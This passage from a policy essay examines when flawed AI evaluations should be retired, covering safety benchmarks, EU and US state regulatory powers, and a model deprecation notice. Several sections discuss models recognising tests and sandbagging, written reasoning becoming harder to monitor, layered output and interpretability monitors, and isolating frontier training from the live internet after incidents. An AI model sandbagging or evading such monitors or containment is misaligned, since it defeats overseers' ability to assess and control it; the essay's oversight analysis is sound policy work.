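Only two of the 210 looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. The exact numbers depend on judgement, and Yu and colleagues describe them as indicative. But the main imbalances are too large for moderate classification errors to change them.

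Testing for known risks is worthwhile, as it is in car safety, but a good score is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence that a model is safe in general. A pass rate is also a poor guide to how often users will meet harmful content, because some requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues estimated this exposure by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 81 percent of test requests for sexual content and 85 percent of those involving violence or extremism. Because requests for sexual content are far more common, the estimated exposure was 115 per 10,000 conversations for sexual content and 12 per 10,000 for violence or extremism. WildChat's users may not be typical, and the calculation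 ignores severity, so one violent answer might do more damage than ten sexual ones.

Weak benchmarks already matter in law. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and five colleagues, all at the European Commission's research centre, reviews about 110 publications criticising benchmarks. It notes that the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks to set accuracy and security requirements for high-risk systems and to classify general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. It also cites evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore report better safety results each year only because its models had become more capable.

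The benchmarks are still worth running despite these faults, because a model that fails one has a real problem that the developer can then fix. Passing shows only that the model handled those particular questions. A regulator can therefore require developers to run the benchmarks and investigate failures, but give no credit for a good score on its own.

### When a model recognises a test

Every evaluation relies on the model behaving under test as it would in use, but a model that recognises the test may respond differently. Eriksson and colleagues cite research in which people deliberately made models underperform on tests, known as sandbagging. A model might also learn to sandbag without anyone intending it, for example if its training rewards it for appearing harmless.

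If a model recognises that it is being tested, its reassuring results become harder to trust than its worrying ones. It may score low on a test of dangerous ability by hiding what it can do, but it cannot score high just by pretending. It may also behave well only because it is being tested, though bad conduct is still a warning. Developers want to use low scores and good conduct as grounds for release.

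Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, but this check is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning that mentions a test is still good evidence that the model has recognised it, but the lack of any mention is now weaker evidence that it hasn't.

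Developers can also compare test results with what a model does in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. The tests may have missed these failures for reasons other than the model recognizing that it was being tested, such as being too short. Adding tests without retiring the old ones made sense here, because the old ones could still catch the failures they were designed for.

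A regulator could accept a reassuring test result only with evidence that the testers checked whether the model recognised the test or deliberately underperformed, and that the model behaves the same way in monitored use as it did in the test. Rejecting every test that a model might recognise would leave the regulator with very few.

### Live internet access during training

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes the change as a response to a series of incidents. The company cited the current limits of alignment research (work on making models behave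 as their developers intend), monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure (IANS, *Rogue AI threat*, 2026).

Monitored live access was an alternative to isolation, in the sense used for SMS codes. A developer could protect the outside world either by keeping a model off the internet or by letting it on and watching what it did. Live access is more convenient but weaker if the monitoring is unreliable. OpenAI ruled it out, which made isolation compulsory and left its monitors as an extra layer.

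A substitute for live internet access was available. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models now use a stored version of the web. This presumably has drawbacks, since a stored copy goes out of date and cannot fully imitate a site that responds to its visitors. A model may therefore first use the live internet after training, when the developer must again rely on monitoring. But by then the developer has been able to test the finished model, whereas a model's behaviour can change throughout training.

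Isolation can also fail, so it needs regular testing. OpenAI has its strongest models test its containment continually, which should reveal weaknesses sooner than an annual inspection would. The company's reasons for removing live access all concern present limits, which suggests that it may one day restore it. A regulator that banned live access should specify what evidence would justify lifting the ban, such as a period in which monitors caught every planted test of forbidden behaviour.

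OpenAI has also proposed a way to make such decisions easier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. If a developer has written down which practices its argument depends on, a regulator can check whether the argument still holds without a doubtful one. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

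### Monitors that look inside the model

Interpretability research tries to determine what a model is computing internally. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on these methods, but its interpretability team says the methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Lindsey says the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is the worry that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write.

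Like a weak login check, an unreliable monitor can still be a useful layer. Suppose one monitor reads a model's output and misses 10 percent of harmful actions, and a second checks the model's internal activity and misses 70 percent of the actions the first one missed. Together they miss 7 percent of all harmful actions.

The internal monitor also becomes more valuable if reading the output becomes less effective. Suppose the output monitor's miss rate rose from 10 percent to 25 percent, and the internal monitor still caught 30 percent of what the output monitor missed. The internal monitor would catch 7.5 percent of all harmful actions, up from 3 percent. Anthropic admits that these tools cannot yet be the main defence, which makes it harder for anyone, including Anthropic, to cite them as a reason for weakening other safeguards. A regulator could make that limit binding and review it as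 the tools improve.

### The detector that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In the company's own evaluation, the tool identified 26 percent of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones. If a university used it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, the tool would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 81. About three-quarters of the students whose essays were flagged would be innocent.

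A layer of protection that does this much harm isn't worth keeping, even though it catches some cheats. A human check would help only if the reviewer had other evidence, such as drafts or an interview, and a reviewer with that evidence would gain little from the detector. OpenAI was right to withdraw its detector even though it had no accurate replacement, because a university is better off with no detector than trusting a bad one.

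As with SHA-1, whether the tool is acceptable depends on its use, and the same error rates might have been tolerable for another purpose. If the tool flagged 12.4 percent of a very large collection of essays, a researcher could use the error rates to estimate that models had written about 20 percent of them, without accusing anybody. The estimate would be sound only if the error rates were the same for those essays as in OpenAI's evaluation, which is a strong assumption.

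### Verdicts

The lack of a substitute is a weaker reason to delay retiring an AI evaluation than it was for SHA-1. Payments stop when a bank's computers lose the only hash function they share with its customers, whereas a developer that stops citing a coding score loses only one piece of evidence. The developer should then assume that its model may have the ability the score was meant to measure until a better test shows otherwise.

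In the table below, "retire" means that an evaluation's result no longer counts as grounds for release. "Keep as a layer only" means that a practice can support a case for release but cannot justify release on its own or replace a stronger practice. The biology questionnaire is the hardest to classify. It is useful as a first screen that takes few resources to run on small or specialised models, some of which may still score low.

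| Practice | Known flaw | Layer or alternative | Does a substitute exist? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, for frontier models | Unfair tasks, and models have seen some answers | Alternative, since developers choose which coding tests to report | Not a proven one | Retire |
| SWE-bench Pro, for frontier models | About 30% of public tasks are broken | Alternative, for the same reason | Not a proven one, though one ranking now uses DeepSWE | Retire |
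| Biology questionnaires | Nearly all new models score high | Alternative if a developer can cite one instead of a harder test | Partly: controlled trials, which are slow and costly | Keep as a layer only |
| Controlled trials with beginners | Results depend heavily on the setup | Layer | Nothing better yet | Keep |
| Safety benchmarks with fixed questions | They miss unfamiliar risks, and most ignore severity | Layer | Partly: open-ended testing | Keep as a layer only |
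| Reading a model's written reasoning | Newer models can do more without writing it down | Layer | Not yet | Keep as a layer only |
| Monitors of a model's internal activity | Not reliable enough alone | Layer | Not yet | Keep as a layer only |
| Monitored live internet access in frontier training | Monitoring and internet security are not yet good enough | Alternative to isolation | Yes: a stored copy of the web | Retire |
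| Isolation from the live internet in frontier training | It can fail, so it needs constant testing | Layer, together with monitoring | None needed | Keep |
| AI-text detector, for judging individuals | It missed most AI-written text and flagged some human writing | Alternative to gathering other evidence | Yes, but slower: drafts and interviews | Retire |

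## Who could order an AI practice retired, and by what procedure

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it could only urge other developers to do the same. A binding order would have to come from a public body with legal power over developers, which would need a fair way to decide which tests to retire. Researchers have drafted a procedure for this. The European Union already has most of the powers needed to use it, while American states have far fewer.

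### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

The most developed proposal is *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025), presented at a workshop that July. It defines "deprecation" as no longer using a benchmark to evaluate current or future models, which is closer to what NIST calls disallowing. It gives seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark. The last column of the table below applies each one to SWE-bench Verified, based on OpenAI's audit.

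| Criterion | What has gone wrong | SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Models score so near the ceiling that further gains reveal little | Nearly: the record was less than three points below the likely ceiling |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test material | Yes |
| Statistical bias | An unbalanced mix of items lets a model score well without the skill | Not shown |
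| High annotation error rate | Too many items have faulty answers or labels | Yes: at least 16.4% of tasks had flaws |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it | No |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test relies on a simplification that no longer holds | Yes: the projects' own checks were poor at grading other people's repairs |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time | No |

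San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for retirement. They cite a study of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which found errors in 6.49 percent of all questions and in 57 percent of the virology questions it analysed, but they don't say whether either figure would be enough for retirement. They want the list to work like case law, with each decision guiding later ones.

This flexibility is useful while the field is young, but it means developers can't predict which test will be retired next, and it makes appeals hard to judge. A regulator could set a threshold by comparing a test's error rate with the score differences people use it to measure. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of flawed tasks was much larger than the latest rise in the record score, so the errors could have hidden or exaggerated the progress. The same error rate would matter less when comparing a model that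 scores 20 percent with one that scores 70 percent.

The procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, reviewers check a benchmark against the criteria by tracking scores, reading published criticism and consulting its users. They then choose between partial and full deprecation. Partial deprecation keeps the sound tasks and repairs or removes the rest, which may be enough if some answers have leaked. Full deprecation suits a test whose task is obsolete or whose basic assumptions have failed.

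In the reporting phase, the body publishes its reasons, evidence and timetable. It also explains how to interpret old scores and names any suitable replacement. It may permit researchers and investigators to keep using the retired test, an exception similar to NIST's legacy use. In the notification phase, the body announces the decision where the benchmark first appeared, marks the benchmark as deprecated in catalogues, and contacts important users whose evaluations may no longer be valid.

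A benchmark's makers can start the process of retiring it, but a government agency or an industry group can also act without them. This matters because a university team may run out of money and abandon its test. In one hypothetical example, a safety institute urgently deprecates a chemistry benchmark before telling its makers. The makers appeal and add new data and compounds, and the institute directs users to the improved version.

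Benchmark makers and other parties can appeal a decision. The body must name a contact and a timeline for resolving the appeal, and must let appellants propose partial rather than full deprecation. San Joaquin and colleagues also recommend a review board of independent experts. They leave open whether a decision stays in force during an appeal. It probably should, because developers can still run the test and lose only the credit for it.

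Under one proposal, the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, would keep a public list of deprecated benchmarks, starting with tests of dangerous abilities, such as those in biology. After each deprecation notice, developers selling in the EU would have to update the documents they publish about their models by a date the office sets.

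To speed up retirement, they recommend blocking access to models that developers tested on deprecated benchmarks. This goes too far, because a developer that ran an outdated test alongside better ones would be worse off than one that never ran it. Giving the outdated test's result no credit is enough.

### What European law allows

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office a better basis for a list than Articles 15 and 51, which San Joaquin and colleagues cite as the source of its authority. Those two are a weak basis because Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and Article 51 concerns which models count as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A test that researchers have shown to be broken presumably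 doesn't meet that standard, so the AI Office could refuse to credit it when deciding whether a developer has complied.

Developers can either use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply or show that they have other adequate means of complying. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing it does not protect a developer that relies on a broken test. It also says that signatories should interpret the safety chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance, so the office could publish its list as guidance. The list would not bind anyone by itself, but developers would know how the office intended to judge them.

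The code already deals with tests that stop working. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must update their report on a model if developments "materially undermine the external validity" of its evaluations. OpenAI's audit was probably such a development for anyone whose safety argument depended on SWE-bench Verified. But each developer decides whether its own argument has been weakened, and an official list would settle that question for all of them.

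A list would matter most for the exemption in the code that lets a developer skip independent outside testing for a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has already passed a full assessment. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks, within a negligible margin. A saturated benchmark makes this condition easy to meet, because if the old model scored 97 percent on a biology questionnaire, a far more capable one might also score 97 percent. The developer must also know of no differences that could materially increase the risk. Even so, the AI Office should begin its list with the benchmarks that developers use for this comparison.

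The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

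If a developer relied on a retired test, the office would first ask for the developer's documents. If these were not enough, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to evaluate a model properly. The developer would have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice could then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

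The European Commission's *Article 93* lists the measures the Commission can request. These include steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation and legal representatives, but the list does not mention Article 55. The Commission can fine a developer for evaluating a model badly, and can restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, but it has no express power to order a better test.

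The Commission's power over safeguards is clearer. If the AI Office's evaluators easily got past a developer's filter and this raised serious concern about systemic risk, it could request stronger protection. In an urgent case, it could keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appeared to be a breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

A list that bound every developer would be harder to adopt. Under *Article 56* of the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can set common rules if the AI Office finds the code of practice inadequate, but that would be a drastic way to retire one benchmark. The office could instead wait for the code's next revision. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says the office will review the code at least every two years. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted only 135 days, less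 than a fifth of that time. The code's chairs suggested allowing emergency updates, but only in very rare cases. Guidance is therefore the best form for the list, with fines reserved for developers that ignore it without good reason.

### What American state laws allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer chooses its own tests. No state body approves the framework, and none can reject a test in it or require the developer to justify using one. The attorney general can sue a developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer would find that defence harder to use if it had cited a low score on a test that a respected body had already retired. A European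 list of retired tests could therefore have some influence in a Californian court.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them each year. The office could probably ask a developer why it still relied on a discredited test and criticise the answer in its report, but the act doesn't expressly empower the office to discount the test's result.

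Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors could also ask for reasons, but their influence would depend on what the audit covers. If they only check whether a developer followed its own framework, they will have to pass a developer that ran a broken test as promised. If they also judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions, a few large audit firms could retire a test in practice by refusing to rely on it.

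| Law | Could the body refuse to credit a named test? | Could it ask for reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in judging each developer | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, except in a lawsuit |
| New York's RAISE Act | No express power | Probably |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No express power | Yes, through auditors, if the audit covers it |

### A notice that names a successor

Suppose the AI Office had issued a retirement notice for SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, the day OpenAI dropped the test. It might have read:

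1. Test: SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks.
2. Decision: full deprecation.
3. Reasons: models have seen some of the answers, and at least 16.4 percent of the tasks are flawed.
4. Effective date: 23 August 2026.
5. Replacement: developers must report scores on SWE-bench Pro.

The six months' notice would have given developers time to switch, but OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro on 8 July, 46 days before the notice would have taken effect. The AI Office would then have had to amend its notice or force everyone to use a faulty test. Developers that had switched promptly would have wasted their effort, so the others would have had a reason to wait again next time.

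Shorter notice would have made things worse, because with one month's notice SWE-bench Pro would have been compulsory for more than three months before OpenAI withdrew its support.

San Joaquin and colleagues made the same mistake in a fictional notice they wrote to illustrate their framework. The notice, which lists real flaws, partly deprecates the original SWE-bench, effective November 2025, and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified three months after that date.

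### The notice redrafted

The AI Office could have avoided the problem by withdrawing credit from the old test without naming a single successor:

1. Scope. This notice covers SWE-bench Verified when a developer uses it as evidence about a model with systemic risk.
2. Dates. From 23 February 2026, no developer may begin relying on the test for a new safety argument. From 23 August 2026, the AI Office will give no credit to a score on it as evidence that a model lacks an ability or needs fewer safeguards.
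3. Continued use. Developers may still run the test and publish the results. A high score may still count as a warning.
4. Other evidence. Developers must still evaluate programming ability, and may choose their own tests. For each test, they must show that independent reviewers checked a random sample of tasks, that they looked for signs of memorised answers, and that models do not already score near the ceiling.
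5. No valid test. A developer without suitable evidence must assume that its model has the ability in question, and apply safeguards to match.
6. Past decisions. In its next report, each developer must list any release decision that depended on the old score and explain whether it still stands.
7. Appeals. Anyone affected may appeal to a named official within 30 days. A board of independent experts will decide within a further 60 days, and may choose partial deprecation. The notice stays in force meanwhile.
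8. Review. The AI Office will reconsider the notice after a year, or sooner if someone submits a repaired version of the test.

This version would not have needed any change after the news about SWE-bench Pro. Developers would probably have found the faults through the sampling in clause 4 before relying on the test. If 30 percent of tasks are broken, a random sample of ten will include at least one broken task 97 percent of the time.

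A drawback of the redrafted notice is that each developer can choose the test that suits its model, and the AI Office cannot easily compare scores from different tests. The office could run a private test on the models that concern it most, but not routinely, because Article 92 allows an evaluation only if a developer's documents are insufficient or the office is investigating a systemic risk.

### Objections to an official list

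The AI Office may lack the expertise to judge tests that the developers' own researchers misjudged. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In 2025, the code's chairs had called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts building up staff and technical skill first among the office's challenges.

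But the AI Office can check faults that others have found, which takes far less work than finding every fault itself. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified required at least 828 reviews, because six or more engineers examined each of 138 tasks. The office could have picked 30 of the 82 flawed tasks at random and had two engineers examine each, which would have taken 60 reviews. If they had confirmed all 30 faults, the office could have been 95 percent confident that at least nine-tenths of the 82 were real. It would need more staff to audit tests that nobody else has examined, which may include the ones that make developers look good.

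The office can also hire outside experts from a standing list, although many of the people who know these tests best have worked for the developers. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A regulator that excluded everyone with such a contract might have few experts left, so it may do better to publish these ties and pair those experts with independent ones.

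Publishing a list might also lead developers to treat every test that isn't on it as approved, and to train their models to do well on those tests. A warning that the list is incomplete would help a little, but private tests would help more. The implementing regulation makes private tests easier to protect by letting the Commission require a developer to switch off logging during an evaluation, so that the questions don't end up in the developer's records and later in its training data.

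More subtly, a developer could try to get a test retired because of its results. If a biology test kept showing that its models were dangerous, the developer could train a model on the answers, report the contamination and ask for the test's removal. Clause 3 of the redrafted notice reduces the incentive to do this, because a high score still counts as a warning even after a low score has stopped counting as evidence of safety. The developer would then need other evidence that its model had memorised the answers and was not dangerous.

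Some firms may respond by testing less. In Europe, the duty to evaluate would remain, and clause 5 would put developers that lack evidence at a disadvantage. This risk is greater in the American states, where developers write their own frameworks and could remove a test that attracts criticism. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for any material change to a framework, which may deter the most blatant cases. It does not cover experimental tests that a developer runs voluntarily and leaves out of its framework. A developer may withhold those results if it fears that a regulator will use them against it, which is another reason not to penalise anyone for running a weak test.

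Retiring a test can also leave a period with no valid one, as happened in coding when OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Pro. Under clause 5, the model is then assumed to have the ability. For coding, this does little harm at the frontier because the assumption is usually correct. In biology it could do more harm, since legitimate researchers may lose access to a harmless model. A developer could reduce that harm by giving vetted users fuller access, which the code lists as an acceptable safeguard.

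In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on benchmarks at all, because a model's score on a safety benchmark does not indicate how it will behave in the real world. They attribute this to how little anyone can interpret the models, and conclude that rules based on benchmarks cannot prevent continuing harm. If they are right, a list of bad benchmarks would be misleading, because it would suggest that the others were good.

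This is a good reason to give no credit for a high safety score, but a failed benchmark is still a useful warning. European law also doesn't depend on benchmarks alone. The code requires open-ended testing, and the methods it suggests include hired attackers and trials with human participants. A regulator that fully accepted the argument would still need a procedure for telling developers that it no longer credited benchmark scores, and could use a retirement notice.

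### Making developers justify each test

Instead of listing bad tests, a regulator could give no credit to any test until the developer had justified it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them, with outside experts reviewing the defence. They identify three assumptions for existing models:

- The developer has thought of all the ways the model could cause harm.
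- A model that fails the test could not do the dangerous task by some other route.
- The testers drew out everything the model can do.

Predicting the dangers of future models requires seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop before a model gains the dangerous ability.

Barnett and Thiergart would let a regulator halt development if a developer failed to justify its assumptions. They think developers might be able to justify some assumptions when the concern is human misuse. When the concern is a model acting on its own, they see no current way to show that testers have found the full extent of its abilities, or that it lacks a route to harm that no human would think of. Applied strictly, their rule could stop most frontier development, whether or not the models were dangerous. A regulator that did not want this could instead disregard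 any test whose assumptions were unjustified and require the developer to rely on stronger safeguards.

The milder version would cover the private tests that developers write for themselves, which a public list cannot. It would also make developers do most of the work. Europe has taken a step towards this by requiring signatories to the code to state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. For a coding test, a developer could write that its argument fails if the model has seen more than a few of the answers.

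But a company can hire people to write plausible justifications, and a regulator would have to assess each one separately. If the regulator instead kept a list of retired practices, it could settle a problem shared by several companies with one decision. For example, models from three companies had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, so it would make little sense to let each company argue that its own scores were sound.

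Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, suggests a public taxonomy of the choices developers make about safety, such as when to stop testing. This lighter approach would reveal those choices without telling developers which to make. On its own, it would leave developers free to make bad choices openly. Combined with a retirement list, it would show the AI Office which tests developers rely on most, so the office could audit those first.
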